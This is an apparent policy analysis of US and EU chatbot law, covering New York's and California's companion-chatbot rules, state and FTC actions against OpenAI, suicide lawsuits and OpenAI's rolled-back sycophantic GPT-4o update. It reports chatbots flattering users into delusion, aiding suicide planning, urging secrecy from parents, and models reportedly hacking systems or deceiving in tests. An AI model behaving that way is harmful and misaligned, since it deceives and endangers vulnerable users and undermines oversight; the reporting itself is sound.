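- **Voice-controlled speakers.** The product must be a stand-alone device that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to stir the user's emotions. ChatGPT is an app, and it can do both.

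ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI are therefore probably companion chatbots under SB 243. *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* (Bellan, 2025) also interprets the law as covering large laboratories such as OpenAI and Meta. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* interprets it as aimed at simulated companionship and not at "ordinary task-based chatbots". Legislators may well have intended that, but their wording is broader. OpenAI has little reason to dispute the definition until someone sues, because it already offers crisis referrals and break reminders.

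### New York's 2025 companion law

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, direct those users to crisis services, and remind people that they are talking to AI. The reminders are due at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, for adults as well as children. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties.

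Legislators took these duties from broader bills. They left out parental permission for minors and liability for chatbots that promote self-harm, Pluribus News reports.

New York's AI companion law is less likely than SB 243 to cover ChatGPT. It defines an AI companion as a system "designed to" simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must do this by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. ChatGPT remembers and discusses personal matters, but OpenAI could argue that it didn't design the chatbot to simulate a relationship and that the chatbot seldom asks about feelings unprompted.

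### The features New York has banned for minors

The new law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), avoids that argument by covering any generative AI with a natural language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. A mathematics tutor that refuses to discuss anything else might be exempt, but ChatGPT almost certainly isn't.

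Operators may not give minors a chatbot with design features that, at any point in a conversation, do any of the following:

1. Suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions.
2. State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
3. Present answers as its personal opinions, or make emotional appeals.
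4. Engage in flattery or sycophancy.
5. Ask about or comment on the user's emotions, unprompted, beyond a direct response.
6. Use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.
7. Deceive minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings.
8. Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation.
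9. Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encourage secrecy about the chats, self-isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults.
11. Optimize engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.
12. Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Several of these bans would change ordinary uses. For example, the first appears to rule out a history lesson in which students interview a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln. The eleventh still lets a company tune its chatbot for longer conversations, as long as this doesn't override a guardrail. The bans on flattery, emotional appeals and personal memory would probably limit engagement more, because they remove some of the ways to increase it.

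The first version of the bill, which the New York State Senate printed in January 2026, would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" and would have let injured users sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to do something self-destructive and the user then did it, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed all of these provisions but broadened the ban on flattery, which had originally covered only flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety.

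### The age check and the penalty

Adults can still use the banned features, but only after the operator has used an approved method to establish that they aren't known minors. The operator must therefore give the restricted version to any New Yorker whose age it hasn't checked.

The attorney general can write rules for these checks. Until those rules are in force, the method must reasonably guard against cheating, and the operator can accept a user's word only if the user says they are a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must work without government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check and can't use it for anything else, unless another law requires it to.

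OpenAI's existing age-prediction system might count as a reasonable method, but the attorney general could decide that a prediction based on someone's chats is too easy to fool. Companies could instead give everyone in New York the restricted version without checking anyone's age, which would be cheaper.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by feature, user or reply. If they were counted by child, the maximum for 40,000 affected children would be $1 billion. A court can also order the company to pay damages, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

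The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and other news reports give the same date. In *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Bot Mutiny mentions a report that gives the date as 1 June 2027, which it couldn't reconcile with the text, and notes that Hochul attached a memo to her approval. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that legislators will amend them, as happened with the RAISE Act, so the date could still change.

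### A lonely fifteen-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old boy has told a general-purpose chatbot his real age. Late one evening, 40 minutes into a conversation, he writes that nobody at school talks to him and that he is going to bed. The chatbot tells him that he is the most interesting person it knows and that it misses him when he is away. It begs him to stay a little longer, mentions a friend he lost last month, and asks how being alone feels.

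| What the chatbot does | California's SB 243 | New York's new law |
|---|---|---|
| Calls him the most interesting person it knows | Allowed | Banned as flattery |
| Says it misses him | Allowed if he knows it is an AI | Banned, because it suggests human emotions and a personal relationship |
| Begs him to stay | Allowed, with no reminder due for another 140 minutes | Banned as an emotional appeal |
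| Mentions the friend he lost | Allowed | Banned, because the information comes from an earlier session |
| Asks how being alone feels | Allowed | Unclear, because he raised the subject himself |

The operator complies with SB 243 if it has told the boy he is talking to AI, posted its warning and published its suicide protocol. Loneliness alone doesn't trigger a crisis referral. If he had written that he wanted to die, the operator's protocol would have required it to refer him to a crisis service.

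The same conversation includes at least four features that New York bans. The penalty could be up to $25,000 if a court counts the conversation as one violation, or $100,000 if it counts each feature separately. The boy's parents couldn't sue under this law, though they could complain on a website that the attorney general must run.

The two states differ even more if the boy never gave his age. SB 243's extra duties would then apply only if the company knew his age some other way. In New York the chatbot's behaviour would still be unlawful, because the company hadn't checked that he was an adult.

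The chatbot could lawfully say that being left out is hard, suggest a relative or school counsellor he could talk to, and help him plan how to join a club.

### What California added in 2026

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom said this might amount to a complete ban for children. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival proposals for a ballot measure on children and AI, but the rules California adopted that September came from its legislature.

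The legislature passed SB 1119, which its sponsors call Adam's Law, on 31 August. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* describes the bipartisan support as "overwhelming". Newsom signed the bill in September, along with a ban on addictive social media features for users under 16.

SB 1119 addresses risks to children with many of the methods that SB 53 uses for catastrophic risks. Operators must assess these risks every year, publish the assessments and submit to independent audits. The audit reports are confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, described by CalMatters, would have required operators, from July 2027, to assess any "new or substantially modified" companion chatbot before releasing it. A new persona would fit those words much better in this bill than in SB 53, because the assessment covers the chatbot's design as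 well as its model.

California also restricts emotionally manipulative behaviour towards children, but *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures". An operator that had tested for begging and trained its chatbot not to do it could therefore defend itself in California even if the chatbot begged the boy to stay. New York's text has no such defence. This makes New York's law easier to enforce, because the attorney general can rely on the transcript, but less fair to a careful company.

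### Other states and Congress

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). These laws impose a few types of duties.

Disclosure requirements are the most common type of rule and the cheapest to comply with. Maine's 2025 law, for example, requires businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine if the customers might otherwise be misled. Other laws, such as SB 243, require crisis protocols. Some states also regulate chatbots that offer mental health support. Utah's 2025 law limits advertising by these chatbots and the sale of their users' data. Rules on conversation design are newer. Washington's 2026 law restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged.

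Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* notes that enacted laws have focused on transparency, while many proposals also cover emotional dependence, age checks and human oversight. It cites a count of 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit.

Two companion chatbot bills in Congress had not become law when New York acted in October 2026. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify ages. The CHAT Act, introduced in September 2025, would require parents' consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. A federal ban would be simpler than New York's list, but its effect on ChatGPT would again depend on how Congress defined a companion.

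### Vague terms

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa relays two of the forum's examples. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", the remark could count as encouragement or as banned flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar the next, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child.

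The law's supporters can answer the first example more easily than the second. The attorney general can issue rules on what counts as flattery, and researchers already have ways to measure sycophancy. Her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), and is unlikely to pursue a company over a single kind word. But the phrase "at any point" means a company can't be sure of that, and a future attorney general may be less restrained. Legislators could have limited the ban to flattery that serves some other purpose. A proposal before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee did this by defining "sycophantic" partly by the main reason for validating the user.

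The peanut example is a drafting mistake. The ban on using old personal information applies whatever the company's reasons, even safety.

Business groups also say the law covers too much. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would cover educational and research tools. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected that a 16-year-old doing research needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old, and proposed protecting only children under 13. Treating all minors alike is crude, but a limit of 13 would have excluded many of the children legislators most wanted to protect. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, cited the death of Adam Raine, who was 16.

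### Free speech

Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. New York also restricts speech by its content, since it forbids a chatbot to express opinions or praise to a minor, and American courts are usually suspicious of such restrictions. Children have free speech rights too, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

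New York could reply that it regulates the design of a product and that a machine has no opinions to express. A federal judge in Florida gave this argument some support in May 2025. In a suit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's death, she declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before an appeals court considered the question. Even if a chatbot has no rights, a court might find that its users have a right to receive its output.

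Of the twelve bans, New York should find it easiest to defend those on sexually explicit material and on deceiving children about being a machine. The ban on personal opinions looks hardest to defend, because it covers a chatbot telling a student which of two novels is better. The law has a severability clause, so a judge could strike down one ban and leave the rest.

Age checks raise a separate free speech question, because adults must pass one to get the full product. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That ruling helps New York only partly, because the Texas law restricted material that states may lawfully keep from children, and a friendly chatbot is not obviously in that category. Bot Mutiny found no court decision or regulation under the new law by the end of October 2026.

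### The privacy cost of age checks

A company has to check adults as well as children to identify which users are children. Some adults will have to submit an ID or a photograph of their face to keep features they already use, and such records are attractive to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos through a contractor that handled age-related appeals.

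New York's deletion rule addresses this danger, and its requirement for an alternative to government ID helps people who don't have one. Users still have to trust that the company deletes the data. Checks that don't use ID also make more mistakes. If an age estimate wrongly classed 5% of a million adults as minors, 50,000 people would lose the restricted features until they proved their age some other way. Most would find this a nuisance, because the chatbot would still answer their questions, but someone who relies on it to remember the details of a long illness would lose more.

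### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

Many young people already turn to chatbots for support. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a study by the research organization RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Some, such as a gay teenager in a hostile family, may have no adult they can safely confide in. Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness for a while, as the trials described earlier found.

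New York still allows a chatbot to answer a teenager who says he is miserable, explain what might help and direct him to a person. It can do this warmly enough without claiming to love him. The trials of sycophantic chatbots also give some reason to think a less flattering one would serve him better.

The ban on old personal information is harder to defend here. A teenager would have to explain himself again every night, and the chatbot couldn't point out that he had slept badly all week. Read literally, the ban would also stop it from using the fact that he had talked about suicide the day before. A company could argue that legislators didn't mean to forbid using this fact to get him help, and that no sensible attorney general would sue over it. But a cautious company might delete the information anyway. Legislators could prevent this, and solve the peanut problem, by letting chatbots use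 earlier information to protect a user from serious harm.

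## Consumer protection and injury lawsuits

A state can sue a chatbot company without a law specific to chatbots. Every American state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Injured people can also sue a product's maker under rules that courts developed for goods such as cars and power tools. These laws don't mention AI and have no threshold for computing power, revenue or users.

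Giving a chatbot away doesn't put it outside these laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its consumer law covers anyone who provides a good or service, "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise". In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI supplies ChatGPT in exchange for money, "valuable consumer data" or both. Florida's suit includes all the main claims that a plaintiff can bring against a free chatbot:

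| Claim | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Deception | A statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
| Unfairness | Substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh |
| Defective design | An unreasonably dangerous design that caused an injury |
| Failure to warn | A known or knowable danger, no adequate warning, and an injury that resulted |

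### How a safety promise becomes evidence

A deception case usually starts with a company's public statements, and OpenAI has made many about safety. Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which has the words "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. The state replies, "Not so." Florida also quotes an OpenAI post that says "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

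To win on that post, Florida must first persuade the court that a reasonable parent would take it as a claim about how ChatGPT behaves. It must then show that the claim was misleading, for example with chat logs in which a teenager got dangerous advice. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, but it can collect a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation only if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

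Specific promises are more useful to a prosecutor than vague ones. Courts usually ignore "puffery" (vague boasts that no sensible person relies on), and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" may count as puffery. A promise to alert parents when a teenager seems to be at risk is much easier to test. A state would therefore want evidence like Common Sense Media's finding that the alerts often came late or not at all, though OpenAI disputes the group's testing methods.

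A company can also deceive consumers by leaving out information. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements show people using ChatGPT to manage their health or run a large farm but don't mention that it can be wrong. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT itself warns users about mistakes. A judge or jury would have to decide whether that warning corrects the impression the advertisements give.

An awkward side effect of this kind of claim is that companies promising a lot about safety give prosecutors more to quote than the makers of companion apps that never mention it. Laws such as SB 53 partly offset this by forcing companies to publish their safety practices.

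### Harm that users can't avoid

An unfairness claim can target a chatbot's design because it doesn't depend on what the company said. Florida alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking "regardless of truth or safety". The state cites the chatbot's flattery, its use of "I", its suggestions of further topics, and a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default. According to Florida, longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy subscriptions.

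The state's most detailed example is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a historic discovery in mathematics. It told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

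Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker. The state cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is the right answer to many questions. It also cites the trial by Fang and colleagues, which linked heavier use to loneliness but didn't show that one caused the other.

OpenAI can say that users could have avoided the harm by closing the app or switching off memory. This argument is reasonable for a typical adult, but less so for a child or someone in the middle of a delusion. Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, as a careful consumer would, and ChatGPT told him it was.

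The last part of the test weighs harm against benefits. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has attacked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Altman's remark is close to the legal argument OpenAI would make. But the court has to weigh the benefits of the practice in dispute, not those of ChatGPT as a whole, so OpenAI would have to defend the chatbot's flattery of users. Evidence that ChatGPT is useful for homework wouldn't help much.

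Florida probably overstates its case when it describes sycophancy as a feature OpenAI designed to manipulate people. Research suggests flattery can emerge simply because raters and users prefer it. But a practice can be unfair even if nobody intended the harm.

### Defective design and missing warnings

Florida also treats ChatGPT as a defective product. In most states, the maker of a defective product is liable for injuries even if it was careful, which lawyers call strict liability. Florida offers three ways to show that the design is defective:

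1. ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida says consumers don't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm.
2. The risks of the design outweigh its benefits.
3. OpenAI could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design.

Florida proposes vague alternatives, such as building a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and listening to the company's own scientists. Florida would have a stronger case if it named a specific change, such as ending a conversation when a user describes a suicide plan, and showed that the change works without cutting off people who need to talk.

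The failure-to-warn claim is simpler. Florida says OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or that teenagers might become addicted to it. A warning is easy to add but might not prevent much harm, just as AI labels did little to weaken the effect of flattery in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### What the FTC has asked for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that ban, but it can get an order telling the company what to change and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for breaking a 2012 order.

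The FTC began asking about chatbots and children before the current investigation. In January 2025 it referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI to the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, objected that the case rested on a misreading of the law and conflicted with the First Amendment.

In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, and enforce age limits. These are some of the most direct questions any regulator has asked about engagement. But the FTC was using its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the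 law. Its similar study of social media companies took nearly four years to produce a report.

The FTC's 2026 investigation could lead to a lawsuit. It began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

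Investigators use these demands to decide whether to sue, and they may decide not to. None of this is a finding that either company broke the law. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. This warning isn't an admission of wrongdoing, because a company selling shares has to disclose such risks.

The reported demands seem to focus on models that hacked other systems or behaved deceptively in tests. The request for marketing material could also matter for consumer chatbots, because the FTC would look there for misleading safety claims.

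### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. It seeks damages, civil penalties and orders barring OpenAI from continuing the alleged unfair practices, misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent. The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. At $10,000 per violation, OpenAI would owe $2 million if the court counted 200 misleading advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million Florida users.

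Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The investigation covers product safety and privacy.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states allege that ChatGPT wins users' trust by being agreeable and then reinforces their delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps them plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska also relies on a newer law about designing online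 services for children.

Some of the court orders the states want would restrict far more than the chatbot. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants a judge to suspend OpenAI's tests of its most advanced models until independent monitors have verified the company's safeguards. The state also wants the court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that their behaviour would respect human values. In September, Florida asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development while its case continues.

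An order like this would restrict OpenAI more than any state frontier law does. The states are unlikely to get everything they ask for, because a judge has to match the order to the violation. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, it is easier to justify making the company correct its advertising or redesign the product than making it stop research on other models. Arkansas has a better argument for stopping that research where it alleges that OpenAI misled the public about those models too, as California does in its separate suit over the hacking incidents.

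OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say it is far from clear that the new version is any safer. Even if it is, they could still seek penalties for earlier conduct.

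### Why states look to the Meta settlement

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. The deal ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to add stronger protections for children and quickly urged its competitors to do the same (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

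The states suing OpenAI are using much the same legal approach. The clearest precedent is New Mexico's separate case against Meta. The state argued that Meta knew its platforms weren't safe for children but told the public they were. In March a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million, for a total of $942 million.

The state can win a case of this kind by showing that the company misled the public, without proving that the product harmed a particular child, which is the hardest thing to prove in a private injury suit. It can also count violations across its whole population. The day after New Mexico's verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. The two juries awarded a combined $381 million, according to The Next Web (2026), which puts the Los Angeles award at about $6 million.

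The comparison with Meta has limits. The 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 had years of research and leaked documents to draw on. Nine states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, and the research on chatbots is newer. OpenAI is also losing money, and $18 billion is more than a third of its annualized revenue but roughly a month of Meta's. OpenAI may therefore be more willing to offer design changes instead of cash.

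### The private cases

Private lawsuits raised many of these issues first. California's SB 243 lets people sue over breaches of its chatbot rules, but the leading cases rely on ordinary injury law.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it.

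That line is hard to draw for a chatbot because its flattery results from how its developer chose to train it but reaches the user as words. A plaintiff would probably do better to challenge the training method or the missing safeguard than any particular sentence.

Conway also let claims continue against Google, which Garcia said had supplied technology for the app. This suggests a company may face liability for contributing to a chatbot that another company runs. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and other judges don't have to follow her ruling.

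*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT itself. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and offered to draft a suicide note. They say OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation. They later alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on discussing suicide to increase engagement. If proven, this would be unusually direct evidence that a company chose engagement over safety.

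OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, and that he broke the company's rules. The two accounts don't entirely conflict, because ChatGPT could have given him a hotline number many times and still continued a harmful conversation. The parents' allegations remain unproven. When Florida repeated them in June 2026, it cited the parents' complaint, not a court's findings.

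By October, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits. In one, the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT advised the gunman. Her claim is harder than the Raines' in one respect, because she must show that OpenAI is responsible for another person's crime.

### Four defences

OpenAI and other chatbot companies have four main defences.

A company can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, a question Judge Conway left open. This defence is strongest against claims about what the chatbot said, and weaker against claims about missing age checks or misleading advertisements.

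**Platform immunity.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for content that someone else provides. OpenAI raised it in the Raine case. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers. Courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. But product makers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would have difficulty arguing that such use was unforeseeable.

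Outside warnings can have the same effect. On 3 December 2026, 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for safeguards to stop people using chatbots to plan shootings, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The letters aren't binding, but a company that has read one can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

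Disputing causation is probably the best defence in a suicide case. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have often treated it as an independent act that breaks the causal link between someone else's conduct and the death. Chat logs help plaintiffs because they record exactly what the chatbot said before the death, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

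OpenAI's terms of use, which send many disputes to private arbitration instead of court, may be another obstacle for a private plaintiff. A state hasn't agreed to those terms, so it can bring its claims in court.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It also settles the main question in the Garcia ruling, in the EU, by defining software as a product even when people use it over the internet.

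The directive also covers software that a company supplies for free in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI earns money from ads and subscriptions, so ChatGPT's free version clearly qualifies. The main exception is for free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, such as a hobbyist's project.

People can claim compensation for death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Diagnosed depression could therefore count, but ordinary loneliness or regret about wasted time would not. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

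The EU's courts haven't decided whether a harmful answer can make a chatbot a defective product under the directive. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had followed a newspaper's incorrect advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. It ruled that the advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could compare a chatbot's harmful answer to that advice. An injured user would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, which seems the better reading when the same fault appears across many conversations.

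### Lawsuits as a form of regulation

Europe has mostly regulated AI through legislation, while the United States increasingly relies on the courts, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* observes. Courts are slow, and the states' main suits against Meta took almost three years to settle. At that pace, the October cases against OpenAI would end in August 2029. Private cases usually begin only after someone has died or suffered serious harm.

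Settlements also leave other companies without clear rules. The Garcia settlement spared the family a trial but left the legal status of chatbot speech unresolved. Meta's settlement binds only Meta, which helps explain why it wanted competitors to adopt the same measures. And lawyers have little reason to sue a small companion app that can't pay damages, even if its design is worse than ChatGPT's.

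Lawsuits can still cover things that most of the chatbot statutes don't. New York's list of banned features protects only minors, while an unfairness claim can also cover a chatbot that makes adults dependent. A court can order a company to change its memory feature or retrain its model. Before trial, both sides must hand over relevant evidence, which could include A/B tests, internal warnings and the reasons for choosing one version over another. The public may never see this material, because judges often keep trade secrets confidential and parties often settle before trial, but a state can insist on publication as part of a settlement.

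Lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying harm. New Mexico's case against Meta depended on what the company knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise a chatbot company not to study whether its heaviest users are getting lonelier. A company with a legal duty to investigate, like the yearly risk assessment in the Digital Services Act, cannot follow that advice.

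## Product launches tested against the rules

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. The rollout had finished three days earlier, and no regulator had publicly asked for the update's removal. Four questions help show how typical this was of chatbot launches: which rule or pledge applied on launch day, whether it required anything before release, who could have stopped the launch, and what actually changed the product.

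### The flattering GPT-4o update

At the time, GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is much more detailed and reveals that some of the company's testers had been uneasy before the launch.

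OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone, but if users' ratings make up 30% of the total, it scores 7.1 and the flattering one 7.6, so training favours flattery.

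The update also included changes to memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI initially thought that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI then put the finished model through its usual checks. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it.

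The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious use and answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

The last check was a hands-on trial by experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

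The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The EU's ban on harmful manipulation was in force, but it would rarely cover ordinary flattery. American consumer protection law also applied, but it doesn't require a company to test a chatbot before release. California had not yet enacted SB 53 or its law on companion chatbots, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were more than three months away.

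That left OpenAI's own rules. Its Model Spec told models not to flatter users, but OpenAI hadn't made breaking that rule a reason to stop a launch. Its safety framework covered catastrophic risks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from it nine days before the rollout, though the old persuasion category would probably not have caught the update. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake. Another researcher thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through usage rules, partly because it is hard to test for before release.

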